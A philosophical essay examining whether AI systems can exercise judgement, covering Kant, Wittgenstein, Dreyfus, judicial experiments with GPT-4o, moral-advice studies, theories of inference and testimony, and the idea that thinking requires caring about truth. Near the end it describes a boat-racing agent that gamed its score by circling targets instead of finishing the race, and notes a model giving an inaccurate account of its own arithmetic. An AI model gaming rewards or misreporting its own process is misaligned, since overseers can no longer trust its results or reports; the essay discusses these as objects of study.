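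Kant could have accepted that, but Aristotle also thought that practical wisdom requires good character. A clever person can find the means to any goal, but a wise person also has the right goals. Kant made a similar distinction when he wrote that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him are equally good as instructions. Nagl (2022), in *Digital Technology*, classes algorithms with such instructions, which Kant called imperatives of skill, because they serve a goal without raising the question of whether it is good. This may be a fair complaint about machines, but it has little to do with the regress, because a poisoner who wonders whether this tea is strong enough to hide the taste has to apply general knowledge to a particular case, just as a doctor does.

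Aristotle also discussed when to depart from a rule. Laws use general terms, and no lawmaker can foresee every case. When the general terms give a bad result, he thought, a fair judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if present. He compared this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone. Unlike the referee, who is unsure whether the rule covers the case, Aristotle's judge knows that it does and still declines to apply it.

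Ludwig Wittgenstein extended the regress to arithmetic, where there seems to be no room for judgement. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines a pupil whose teacher has asked him to keep adding 2. The pupil gets as far as 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he has been doing the same thing all along. Perhaps he understood the order as "add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000", which fits every number he had written before. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil could misunderstand that too, and someone who has run out of justifications can only answer, "This is simply what I do." Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, and that following a rule is a practice that people train one another in.

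If Wittgenstein was right, even calculating rests on something other than following instructions, but this gives people no advantage over machines. Training disposes most pupils to write 1002 after 1000 when adding 2, and a calculator's construction disposes it to display the same number. Some readers argue that a calculator showing 1004 would be malfunctioning only because people built it to add. But on this reading, a pupil who writes 1004 is wrong only because other people have a practice of adding, so he also depends on something outside himself.

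The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used ideas like these to criticise the artificial intelligence research of his time, much of which tried to build intelligence from explicit facts and rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that a program built this way would need rules for telling which of its facts mattered in a given situation, and then rules for applying those rules. He and his brother Stuart later described how people become skilled. A learner driver, for example, changes gear at the speed her instructor has named. After some years she does it by the sound and feel of the engine, without thinking about her speed. The brothers thought that she had stopped using the rule, not that she had memorised it so well that she now followed it unconsciously.

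The regress supports Dreyfus's case against programs that must interpret every rule using another rule, but not the claim about drivers, which is a hypothesis in psychology. The driver notices no rule, but this is weak evidence that her brain isn't using one. Dreyfus also held that people can tell what matters because they have bodies, needs and a life among other people. That might be true, but the regress gives no reason to believe it, since a referee with a body would face the same sequence of rules as one without.

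### From "no rules" to "no machines"

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, the philosophers Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera argue that people can appreciate and respond to situations in ways that nobody can codify. If anyone could codify these abilities, they argue, programmers would probably already have coded them into machines. They conclude that AI systems cannot have the insights that come from such abilities.

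This step depends on what counts as a rule. A rule can be an instruction that someone states and someone else follows, like the football laws or MYCIN's rules. The regress and the example of the driver both concern rules of this kind. But "rule" can also mean a mathematical description of what a system does, whether or not anyone has ever stated it. A neural network's arithmetic is a rule in this second sense, and perhaps a physical description of a referee's brain is too.

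Reading handwriting shows why the difference matters. Nobody has written instructions that separate every handwritten 4 from every 9, since people leave the top of a 4 open or closed and give a 9 a straight or curved tail. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network on several thousand digits from American envelopes, each labelled with the right answer. It misread only about 5% of digits it had not seen before. The researchers did not codify the difference between a 4 and a 9, and the network does not look up a statement of it. If "uncodifiable" means that no one can write the instructions, then machines have been doing uncodifiable things for decades.

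Wood and Rebera know that networks learn from data, and their paper is about opaque systems of this kind. They could say that human sensitivity is uncodifiable in a stronger sense, meaning that even a trained network could not capture it. But then the difficulty of stating rules would no longer be evidence for their claim, because the rules for reading digits are just as hard to state, and networks learn to read digits.

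Kant's remarks about examples make the inference look even weaker. He thought that people who know the rules improve their judgement by practising on cases, and a network improves in a similar way. He would not have said that the network judges, because he thought judgement belonged to a mind that thinks with concepts, but that is a further condition which the regress does not establish.

Dreyfus changed his argument as the machines changed. In the 1992 edition of his book, he accepted that neural networks avoid the problem with rules, but doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared our bodies and needs. The pneumonia model that wrongly treated asthma as protective is the sort of failure he had in mind. His doubt is reasonable, but it is now about how often networks go wrong and on which cases, so the evidence on diagnosis and forecasting is relevant to it, though it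 was never relevant to the regress.

### Where a program's purpose comes from

A defender of human judgement can accept that networks sort cases and still hold that their sorting means nothing until people give it a purpose. Most people can follow a cookery book's instruction to add a dash of salt. The designer of a cake machine has to decide how much salt that is, and when and where in the bowl to add it. The finished program contains these decisions but cannot reconsider them, and its arithmetic relates to cake only because somebody has connected it to flour and an oven. On this view, calculation never replaces judgement, because every program is made from earlier human judgements.

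People still have to make such decisions when a program learns from data. They choose the data, label the examples and decide what counts as success. Some programs find groups in unlabelled data, which resembles reflecting judgement. If doctors had given such a program the records of every pneumonia patient in Los Angeles in 1981, it might have put those five men together. But somebody would have had to decide how similar two patients must be to belong to the same group, and then whether the group was a disease, a fault in the records or just the patients of one hospital.

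The philosopher Jeff Malpas takes a similar position in *The Necessity of Judgment* (2020). He rejects the common assumption that judgement is just a calculative or quantitative process, arguing that facts always require interpretation. A patient's temperature of 38.5 degrees, for example, means something different the day after an operation than after a week in bed.

All this is true of how people make and use programs, and it is a good reason to ask who chose the data and why. But it does not mean that the machine fails to judge the case in front of it. Lawmakers wrote the rules the referee applies, other people decided what football was for, and older referees taught her what an unnatural arm looks like. If getting its purposes from others disqualified a machine from judging, the referee would be disqualified too.

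Unlike the cake machine, the referee can notice that the handball rule has started to produce silly results and argue that the league should change it. People revise their categories as they use them, while a simpler program treats its categories as fixed. The difference is less clear between the referee and a language model, which can point out that a question rests on a false assumption or that a category does not fit. Researchers can test how reliably models do this without prompting. Even if people must judge at some point in the making of every program, it may be enough for them to do so once, when they design it, so the argument gives no reason to have a person decide each case.

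### Noticing what matters

Wood and Rebera's main example is a targeting system that might correctly identify an enemy soldier whom the laws of war allow an army to kill, but miss that he is bathing or sitting in the sun. Facts like these don't affect whether he is a legitimate target, but they have often made soldiers hold their fire. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell did not shoot at an enemy who was running along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands.

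Wood and Rebera argue that nobody could train a targeting system on every fact that might bear on a decision to kill. But Orwell had not been taught in advance that trousers could matter either. He recognised their importance from what he already knew about people, so the comparison between him and a machine depends on how well the machine can apply what it has learned to new cases. A system that has only learned to tell soldiers from civilians will probably do this badly. A language model that has learned from a great deal of writing about war, including Orwell's, might well mention the trousers if someone asked whether there was any reason not to shoot.

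Nobody had to ask Orwell, however. Wood and Rebera point out that something important can make people stop even when they aren't looking for it. This ability is a better candidate for a human advantage than uncodifiability, and it does not depend on a theory of rules. Researchers could test for it by including the crucial fact among dozens of others, asking people and machines only to identify the target, and recording how often each group mentions that fact.

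They also have an argument that works even if machines can notice such things. Soldiers already train to size up situations, and experienced people can apply the same skill to the machines they use. An operator can get to know an opaque system much as a handler knows a dog, by learning the signs that it is near its limits. The bail judges' record is discouraging, since most of them did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. But a dog handler sees right away when the dog makes a mistake, while a judge may not learn for months, if ever, that a defendant missed a court date. Operators who got quicker feedback might do better than the judges.

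In Wood and Rebera's account, judgement can also be depleted. A commander may have enough to handle the present threat, but not if the enemy opens a second front while she is short of sleep. If she has no safer way to reduce her load, she might let an autonomous system intercept incoming missiles so that she can think properly about everything else. On their view, valuing human judgement is sometimes a reason to hand a decision to a machine, and good judgement includes recognising when you are too tired to judge well.

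### Judges, students and a language model

Law provides a more direct test, because judges have to apply general rules to particular people. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case from an international tribunal. Each judge saw one of four versions of the case. The defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, for legally irrelevant reasons, and a precedent either supported the lower court's ruling or did not.

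The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools in the same experiment. The students followed the precedent, not sympathy. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the experiment's case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which behaved like the students. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which a language model drafted and they lightly edited, describes how they tried to make GPT-4o act more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would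 rule and told it outright to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

If judgement means applying a given rule to a case, GPT-4o showed more of it here than the judges did, although the legal issue was simple and only about eight of the 31 judges saw each version. The judges' indifference to precedent does not seem to be due to the small sample. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports a similar experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, which also found no effect of precedent.

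Posner and Saran nevertheless think GPT-4o was the worse judge. They call the human judges' apparent weakness "actually a strength", because people can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results (quoted in Norton and Rapoport, *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, 2025). They add that the model decided as students do, and that hardly anybody thinks students make better judges than professionals.

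The comparison with students is weak evidence. Experienced judges may be better than students at running a trial or spotting a lying witness and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. The appeal to departing from rules is more interesting, since it is Aristotle's point about the lead ruler. But his fair judge departs from a rule for a reason that the lawmaker would have accepted. The experimenters chose legally irrelevant characteristics, and the judges did not cite them to defend their decisions. The results could mean that the judges were correcting the law without admitting it, or that they simply liked one defendant better.

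Norton, a bankruptcy judge, describes a third way of dealing with a bad rule. If the law compels her to reach a result she dislikes, she will "hold my nose and do it", perhaps with a footnote urging the higher court to reconsider. An experiment that records only who won the appeal could not distinguish such a judge from GPT-4o, even though she has seen what is wrong with the rule.

GPT-4o may have resembled a strict rule-follower because of what judges write, rather than because machines can only follow rules. Posner said in a lecture that AI learns from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, 2026). Judges leave sympathy out of those opinions, as they did in the experiment, so a model that learned from them would also learn to treat sympathy as irrelevant.

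Posner also described a later experiment in which judges and models had to work out which state's law governed a dispute. Some versions used a precise rule and others a looser standard, which should leave more to judgement. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes about the facts or the law. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than the standard, though the difference may have been due to chance. The model made no mistakes under either. This is some evidence against the idea that machines cope only with precise rules, but the standard was still an easy one, because it had a correct answer that the experimenters could score.

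A critic can reply that none of these results matters because the model is not doing law at all. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would get them from correlations among features such as syntax patterns in legal texts. This objection is about the grounds of a decision, so no score could answer it. Assessing it requires an account of what it is to decide for a legal reason, which the idea of applying rules to cases does not provide.

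### Moral advice and reworded cases

Courts have statutes and precedents to apply, but someone deciding whether to tell a friend that her husband is unfaithful has hardly any agreed rules to follow. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues took 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4o write advice on each. About 900 Americans rated the answers and, on average, found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

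The word "perceived" in the title matters because the raters were not experts and nobody had an independent list of right answers. The study shows that people receive a model's moral advice well, which is important if many of them will follow it. It is weak evidence that the advice was good, since fluent and considerate writing would raise the ratings whether or not it was. But it is evidence against the expectation that readers would find a machine's moral advice obviously hollow.

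Agreement with people's opinions is not a much better test. Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained a system called Delphi on 1.7 million moral judgements, many of them from paid online workers. On examples it had not seen, Delphi matched the human verdict 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. But when a user asked "Can I kill a tyrant?", Delphi returned "It's wrong", and when the user capitalised "Tyrant", it returned "It's okay".

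We can recognise that failure without knowing the right answer about tyrants, because a verdict should depend on the case and not on the spelling. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested more capable models for a similar fault. They first gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 Americans, and the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. In a second study they reworded the questions so that the same choice was sometimes a "yes" and sometimes a "no". Most of the models leaned towards "no" whichever choice it stood for, but the people did not. A model with this habit might answer "no" both to "Should I report my colleague?" and to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?"

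In those tests, people responded to the dilemma, while the models also responded partly to its wording. This is a real defect in judgement, but it may not be permanent. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training had probably caused the bias. Developers could therefore change it, and newer models may not share it. People have similar faults. Wills, introducing an experiment on evidence order with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, notes that the order in which evidence arrives can affect how even professional judges assess a criminal case.

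A model can also give consistent advice that another model would reject. Suppose a seller has promised a machine for £100 to a buyer who would have to pay £120 elsewhere, and a stranger then offers £150. If the seller breaks the contract and pays the buyer £20 in compensation, the buyer loses nothing and the seller is £30 better off. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five models gave 158,388 answers to questions of this type. When the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Both models had the same facts and the same law on damages, so the disagreement must come from something else, such as how much weight each gives to keeping a promise.

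## Reasoning for reasons, and answering for what one says

A judge could reach the right verdict by tossing a coin, without having a legal reason for it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi objected to machine judges on similar grounds, because predicting what a good judge would decide is not the same as deciding for a legal reason. Many philosophers have thought that only human beings can believe or act for reasons in the full sense. They developed this idea mostly by comparing people with animals, and applied it to machines later.

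### Language and general reason

Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that other animals can signal pleasure and pain with their voices, but that only humans have speech, which lets them discuss what is just. John Locke thought animals could not form abstract ideas. René Descartes also compared people with machines, partly because he thought animals were machines. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he imagined a machine that looked exactly like a human being and suggested two ways to tell it from a real one.

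Descartes proposed two ways to tell a machine from a person. The first was to talk to it. Somebody might build a machine that cried out when touched, but Descartes thought that no machine could give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it. The second was to try it on many different tasks. A machine may do one thing better than people, as a clock keeps better time, but he thought it would need a separate arrangement of parts for each task. He called reason a "universal instrument" because people can use it in any situation.

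Language models challenge both tests. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It predicted that the roll would move towards the lower side, although nobody had built in a component for reasoning about toilet rolls. Rothschild offers this only to illustrate his claim that language models make reasonably good inferences about most subjects people reason about, even if models like GPT-4 were poor at long, careful arguments.

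He also claims that no AI system without extensive training in language can yet do this. Language leaves out most of the detail in a scene, whereas even half a minute of poor-quality video takes up almost as much storage as *War and Peace*. Language also keeps what people care about, and Rothschild thinks this selection makes it much easier to work out what happens next. If he is right, Descartes's two tests are closely connected, because a machine that learns to talk acquires much of its general reasoning in the process.

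Descartes may have been less wrong about machines than he seems. *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bête Machine Doctrine* challenges the usual reading that he thought machines could not imitate some human behaviour. He was fairly cautious about the second test, at least. He wrote, long before there were machines with billions of adjustable numbers, that it was impossible "for all practical purposes" for a machine to have enough different parts to cope with everything in life.

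Noam Chomsky revived the language test in the 1960s. As Carchidi (2024) explains, Chomsky described ordinary human speech as stimulus-free, unbounded and appropriate. A person's situation does not force her to say any particular thing, she can produce endless new sentences, and what she says still fits the situation. A language model's replies are also endlessly varied and usually fit, but it is harder to say whether they are stimulus-free. A model may answer the same question differently each time, but a random draw explains the difference, and Chomsky did not mean randomness by freedom. A person's remarks may also have causes that fully explain them, and more conversation with either the person or the model would not settle whether their remarks are stimulus-free.

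According to *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), Turing knew of Descartes's test when he proposed his own. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* reports an experiment in which judges took the model LLaMa-3.1-405B for a human 56% of the time, Weizenbaum's ELIZA 23% of the time, and GPT-4o 21% of the time. GPT-4o can answer far more questions than ELIZA, so passing for a human is a poor measure of the ability that interested Descartes. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes disagreement about whether models have passed Turing's test and what passing would mean.

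Even perfect conversation might not prove that a machine thinks. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, that stores a good reply to everything a judge might say. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) retells the story, a large and clever team worked out all the replies in advance. Blockhead only looks them up, so it doesn't seem intelligent.

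Nobody could build Blockhead, because even with only 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 20 turns, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. Language models cannot work by looking up stored replies either. Rothschild points out that there is not enough text in the world for them to have copied all their answers. Block's example is still a good reason to care how a system produces its replies.

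Until recently, fluent conversation was good evidence of a mind because only people could keep it up. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare our reaction to language models with seeing faces in clouds, because coherent or sympathetic sentences give us the impression of a mind even when we have little other evidence of one. They do not claim that the impression is always wrong. GPT-4o's answer about the toilet roll is good evidence that it can make inferences about objects, because the question tested that ability. The answer is much weaker evidence that the model is aware of anything.

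### Stepping back from one's own reasons

Kant held that a thinker must be able to add "I think" to any of her thoughts, and that being able to think of oneself as "I" raises people far above other animals. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard develops this into an account of why people need reasons. An animal that sees food and wants it will go and get it. A person can notice that she wants it and ask whether wanting it is a good reason to take it. She can also ask whether seeming to see food is a good reason to believe it is there. Korsgaard thinks that once we can ask such questions, we cannot act or believe without some answer to them.

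*Judging as Inviting Self-Trust* (Hinchman, 2007) gives an example that fits her description well. A hiker has lost the trail just after hearing wonderful news. She has a hunch that the trail is to the right and feels like charging off in that direction. But she can reflect that she is too giddy to rely on her hunches. She is then assessing herself as a judge of where the trail is, though she has learned nothing new about it.

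Matthew Boyle thinks that reason changes what it is for a human being to believe something, and doesn't just add an ability to check the same sort of beliefs that animals have. A person who believes something for a reason ordinarily knows what her reason is without having to observe herself. If a friend asks her why she thinks the bank is shut, for example, she gives what she takes to support her belief, that it is Sunday. She does not investigate how her brain produced the belief.

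A language model can do something that looks like stepping back, such as writing that its first answer was hasty and then correcting it. But its account of its own reasoning may be wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes how one model added 36 and 59. Part of the network estimated the total while another part worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

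People make similar mistakes. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best made. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice.

Boyle could reply that the shoppers were wrong about what caused their choice but not about their reasons. A shopper may sincerely have thought that the stockings on the right felt better, even if she thought so only because of their position. But a similar defence works for the model, since carrying the 1 does show that the answer is 95. It is harder to say whether the model has a point of view that its explanation expresses, and more accurate explanations would not settle this, though they would make the model more useful to us.

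### Taking one thing to support another

In *What is inference?*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012) tries to state exactly what reasoning for a reason involves. In his example, you wake up and remember that it rained last night. You know that if it rained, the streets are wet, so you conclude that they are wet. Boghossian counts this as an inference only if you take the rain to support your conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. He calls this the taking condition.

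The condition excludes cases where one thought merely sets off another. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, describes a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought causes the second. But he does not treat his enjoyment as evidence of other people's suffering, so it would be silly to accuse him of reasoning badly.

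We might suppose that taking premises to support a conclusion just means having one more belief, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is too. Lewis Carroll had shown in 1895 that this leads to trouble. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has Achilles try to persuade a Tortoise of a small step in geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
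- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks him to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, lets Achilles write C in his notebook, and still does not accept Z. When Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C, the Tortoise replies that this is another claim he might doubt, though he is happy to accept it if Achilles writes it down as D. Then Z has to follow from A, B, C and D, so they need E. Months later Achilles has written down more than a thousand premises and has not reached Z.

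The Tortoise accepts A and B, which are enough to support the conclusion, but he does not draw it. Another premise would not help, because he would still have to draw the conclusion from the larger set. So taking the premises to support the conclusion must be something other than accepting a further premise, just as applying a rule, in Kant's regress, had to be something other than following a further rule.

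The way a computer is built lets it escape this regress, as it does Kant's. A programmer can store "it rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet" as data, and add an instruction, which is not itself a premise, that makes the machine write "the streets are wet" whenever it finds both. But the machine may still be like the gloomy man, going from one sentence to the next without taking the first to support the second.

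Boghossian also has to explain how people avoid the regress. If you needed an inference to take your premises to support your conclusion, that inference would need its own taking, and so on. He answers that in basic cases it simply strikes you that the conclusion follows. You might also seem to need an inference to get from the taking to the conclusion. He compares you to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. Her intention guides the shot without her having to work out what it implies. This second answer applies equally to machines, since a program can contain a general instruction that guides what it does in each case. It is less clear that a conclusion ever strikes a machine as following, as the first answer requires.

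Boghossian himself excludes machines on other grounds. He says that in the kind of inference that matters in the theory of knowledge, the thinker makes the premises her basis for the conclusion, and other people can assess whether that basis is good and hold her responsible for reasoning well or badly. He rules out "machine inferences" because we do not hold machines responsible for their reasoning, though we might hold their designers or users responsible. But he says that he is stipulating which kind of inference interests him, so the exclusion follows from how he uses the word "inference" and does not show what machines are unable to do.

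His stipulation also excludes animals. Hilary Kornblith had argued that the piping plover reasons. It lures predators away from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing, but stops doing this for an animal it has learned is harmless. Boghossian doubts that the plover could have done otherwise in the sense that responsibility requires.

Human inferences can be almost as automatic. When people see that it has rained, few consciously think about what this supports before reaching for their boots. Boghossian replies that they tacitly take the rain to support their conclusion. He compares this to unlocking a phone, where at first you follow the instructions and after a while your finger does it while you think about something else. You still know the instructions, and if the phone does not open you will try to recall them. He adds that even when an inference is quick, people can always put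 "so" before its conclusion.

Other philosophers think the condition asks too much. Wright (2012) would drop it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference. In Mark Richard's example, a light will not go on, and it occurs to you that you probably pulled out a wire when you changed the bulb. You never noticed the process that gave you this idea, but Richard thinks you are responsible for the belief because you can decide whether to keep it. Boghossian replies that to decide this, you would have to ask whether the idea follows from what you know, which would be explicit reasoning.

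*Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes to replace the condition with a version of Moore's paradox. The philosopher G. E. Moore observed that it is absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it." It is also odd to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so," and a theory of inference should explain why. Boghossian thinks his theory does, because the speaker would be denying the support she takes her premises to give.

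If people can take premises to support a conclusion without noticing, it is harder to deny that machines can. We credit a person with tacit taking because she says "so", gives up the conclusion when shown that a premise is false, and can usually explain the connection if asked. Language models often do all of these things. They learned to do so from human writing and may only be imitating the signs of taking, but showing this would require evidence other than the signs, and Boghossian's account of quick inference does not supply any. If we require conscious taking instead, much ordinary human reasoning fails the condition too.

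### Standing by what one says

Boghossian makes responsibility one feature of inference, while the philosopher Robert Brandom thinks it is involved in every judgement. In his view, to assert something is to take on a duty to give reasons for it if someone challenges you, and to accept what follows from it. Someone who claims that a pipe is solid copper should also accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no idea that this is a reason to leave, does not understand what he has said.

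Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, apply this theory to machines. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To assert a claim is to perform an act for which one is responsible.
2. So only something that we can hold responsible for its acts can assert a claim.
3. We cannot hold machines responsible for their acts.
4. So machines cannot assert claims, and their outputs are not testimony.
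5. If an output is not testimony, it does not by itself give anyone a reason to believe or do anything.
6. So a machine's output gives people a reason only if a human being vouches for it.

Sparrow and Flenady do not state premise 5 separately, but they need something like it to get from 4 to 6.

They note that most writers on AI ethics accept premise 3. Their own reason is that we can hold someone responsible only if it makes sense to think of them as feeling remorse or suffering punishment. We tell remorse from irritation by people's faces and voices, and they ask what it would mean for something that looks like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. They admit that this is controversial and say the rest of their argument needs only the conclusion that machines are not moral agents.

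An obvious objection is that a thermometer gives us reasons for belief without being responsible for anything. If it reads −5 °C, I have a good reason to bring my plants indoors. Sparrow and Flenady answer with Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. Someone who knows this can infer from a squawk that something red is nearby, but that person, not the parrot, is responsible for the inference. They add that when we rely on a machine, somebody such as its designer or a regulator has usually vouched for it already.

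This is true of most thermometers, but many things that nobody has vouched for also give us reasons. For example, a narrow ring in a tree trunk may be evidence of a dry year. A scientist who relies on it is responsible for her conclusion, but the ring was evidence before she took responsibility for anything. Sparrow and Flenady could say that she vouches for tree rings when she checks that they match rainfall records. In that case, premise 6 means only that we should have some evidence that a source is reliable before we rely on it, and that applies to human strangers too.

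Sparrow and Flenady's argument is more convincing as an account of what we lose when a machine's output replaces someone's word. If a forecaster tells a farmer that it will stay dry, he can ask her why, and complain to her if it rains. He can't do either with a barometer. A language model is somewhere in between, because it will offer reasons and draw further conclusions from what it has written. Sparrow and Flenady accept that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured and not green, but say it still cannot stop at a red light, or bear responsibility if it fails to. But the software in driverless cars does stop at red lights, and engineers could connect a language model to a car's brakes. The argument therefore depends entirely on the claim that a language model cannot bear responsibility.

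Sparrow and Flenady's argument may also require too much responsibility of someone who testifies. When a five-year-old tells her parents that there is a man at the door, they treat this as testimony, although they would not hold her fully responsible as a moral agent. They expect her to understand what she is saying and to take it back if she was wrong, and they will stop believing her if she keeps making things up. A machine might meet these expectations, since it can withdraw a claim and its users can stop trusting it. Perhaps the machine must also mind being wrong, as the child might, but Sparrow and Flenady would then need to show that minding is necessary for testimony as well as for moral responsibility.

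Sparrow and Flenady do describe well how people deal with machines' mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard the case of Jake Moffatt, who had asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. It wrongly told him he could apply for one after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot because it was on the airline's website.

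A person can vouch for a machine without being able to explain how it works. Sparrow and Flenady think it may be enough that someone with a record of good judgement has watched it work reliably over time. They also worry that we will hold people responsible for outputs they had no way to check. For example, a hospital might make a doctor sign hundreds of machine diagnoses that she has no time to read.

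People have a real role in vouching for a machine's decisions, but, as with designing a program, doing it once may be enough. An engineer might approve a system and then answer for a million of its decisions without looking at any of them. This would be inadequate only if the people affected are owed more than an answer about the system as a whole.

### Caring whether it is right

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that the main difference between people and computers is that people care. In 1979 he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He later argued that people can think about the world only because they hold their thoughts to a standard and refuse to accept results that the standard rules out.

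Something like this happened in 2011, when physicists in Italy measured tiny particles called neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, which accepted physics rules out. They could have ignored the conflict, but they kept looking for a mistake and eventually found a badly connected cable. If nobody had found a mistake and other laboratories had got the same result, physicists would have had to reconsider their theory. Haugeland thought that a system indifferent to such conflicts is not really thinking about neutrinos, however well it calculates.

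Brian Cantwell Smith builds on Haugeland in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He says present machines do "reckoning", which means manipulating representations without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. He accepts that machines may reckon far better than people. Judgement, in his demanding sense, is careful thought that rests on ethical commitment and leads to responsible action suited to the situation. To judge, a system must be concerned with the world itself and tell things apart from its representations of them. It must also distinguish between what is actual, only possible and impossible, and care about getting all these distinctions right.

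For example, a satnav may direct a driver across a bridge that a flood has washed away. The driver knows that the map is supposed to match the road, and that following it here would put her in the river. Smith would say that the satnav has the map but no sense that there is a road. He thinks the same is true of language models, and that we are the ones who take their outputs to be about roads or tumours. He sees nothing in current methods that would give a machine the driver's stance towards the world, though he does not claim that only human beings could ever judge.

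Smith's claim is about a stance, not a skill, so a machine's high scores do not refute it. But the claim should still affect what we expect to observe. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a closed door where its map shows an open one can correct the map, so in a very limited sense it already treats the map and the room as different things. Researchers could set a harder test by giving a system measurements that cannot all be right and checking whether it detects the conflict without prompting, looks for the cause, and reports the problem even when leaving it out would earn a higher score.

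A system can fail such a test. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where it could steer in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored higher than human players. The program did not care about racing. This does not show that every machine is the same, and students who memorise old exam papers also chase points at the expense of the subject.

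It is harder to say what would count as passing. Suppose a system gives up points to report a faulty sensor. Its developers may have trained it to report faults, so perhaps it is only doing what earned rewards. But parents also reward children for telling the truth, and we do not conclude that honest adults only pretend to care about it. We believe an adult cares because she is honest in situations nobody prepared her for, even when she loses something by it, and because her honesty fits with the rest of what she does. We could look for the same pattern in a machine. Researchers could also examine whether a network processes a claim differently when it relies on the claim than when it only writes the claim as part of a story.

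Smith might say that a machine could do all this and still not care, because nothing is at stake for it. If he means that it would stop correcting itself when things became difficult, we can test that. If he means that it has no feelings, or no life that could go well or badly, we would have to find out whether machines are conscious or have interests of their own, and we won't learn that by testing how well they judge.

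Smith accepts that judgement in his sense is an ideal that people often fall short of. A clerk with forty files to clear before lunch may approve each one without wondering whether anything in it is true. If we have a person decide because people care whether they are right, it matters whether this clerk cares, and we can't conclude that from the fact that people are capable of caring.

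## Choosing values, and choosing when neither option is better

Even a clerk who cares about every file needs a standard for what counts as a good decision. A calculation also depends on such a standard. The patient choosing between surgery and radiotherapy could not add up her totals until she had given life with a lasting injury a score, which did not come from the arithmetic. If machines cannot supply that score either, choosing values might be the "something further" in premise 1.

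### Prediction and judgement

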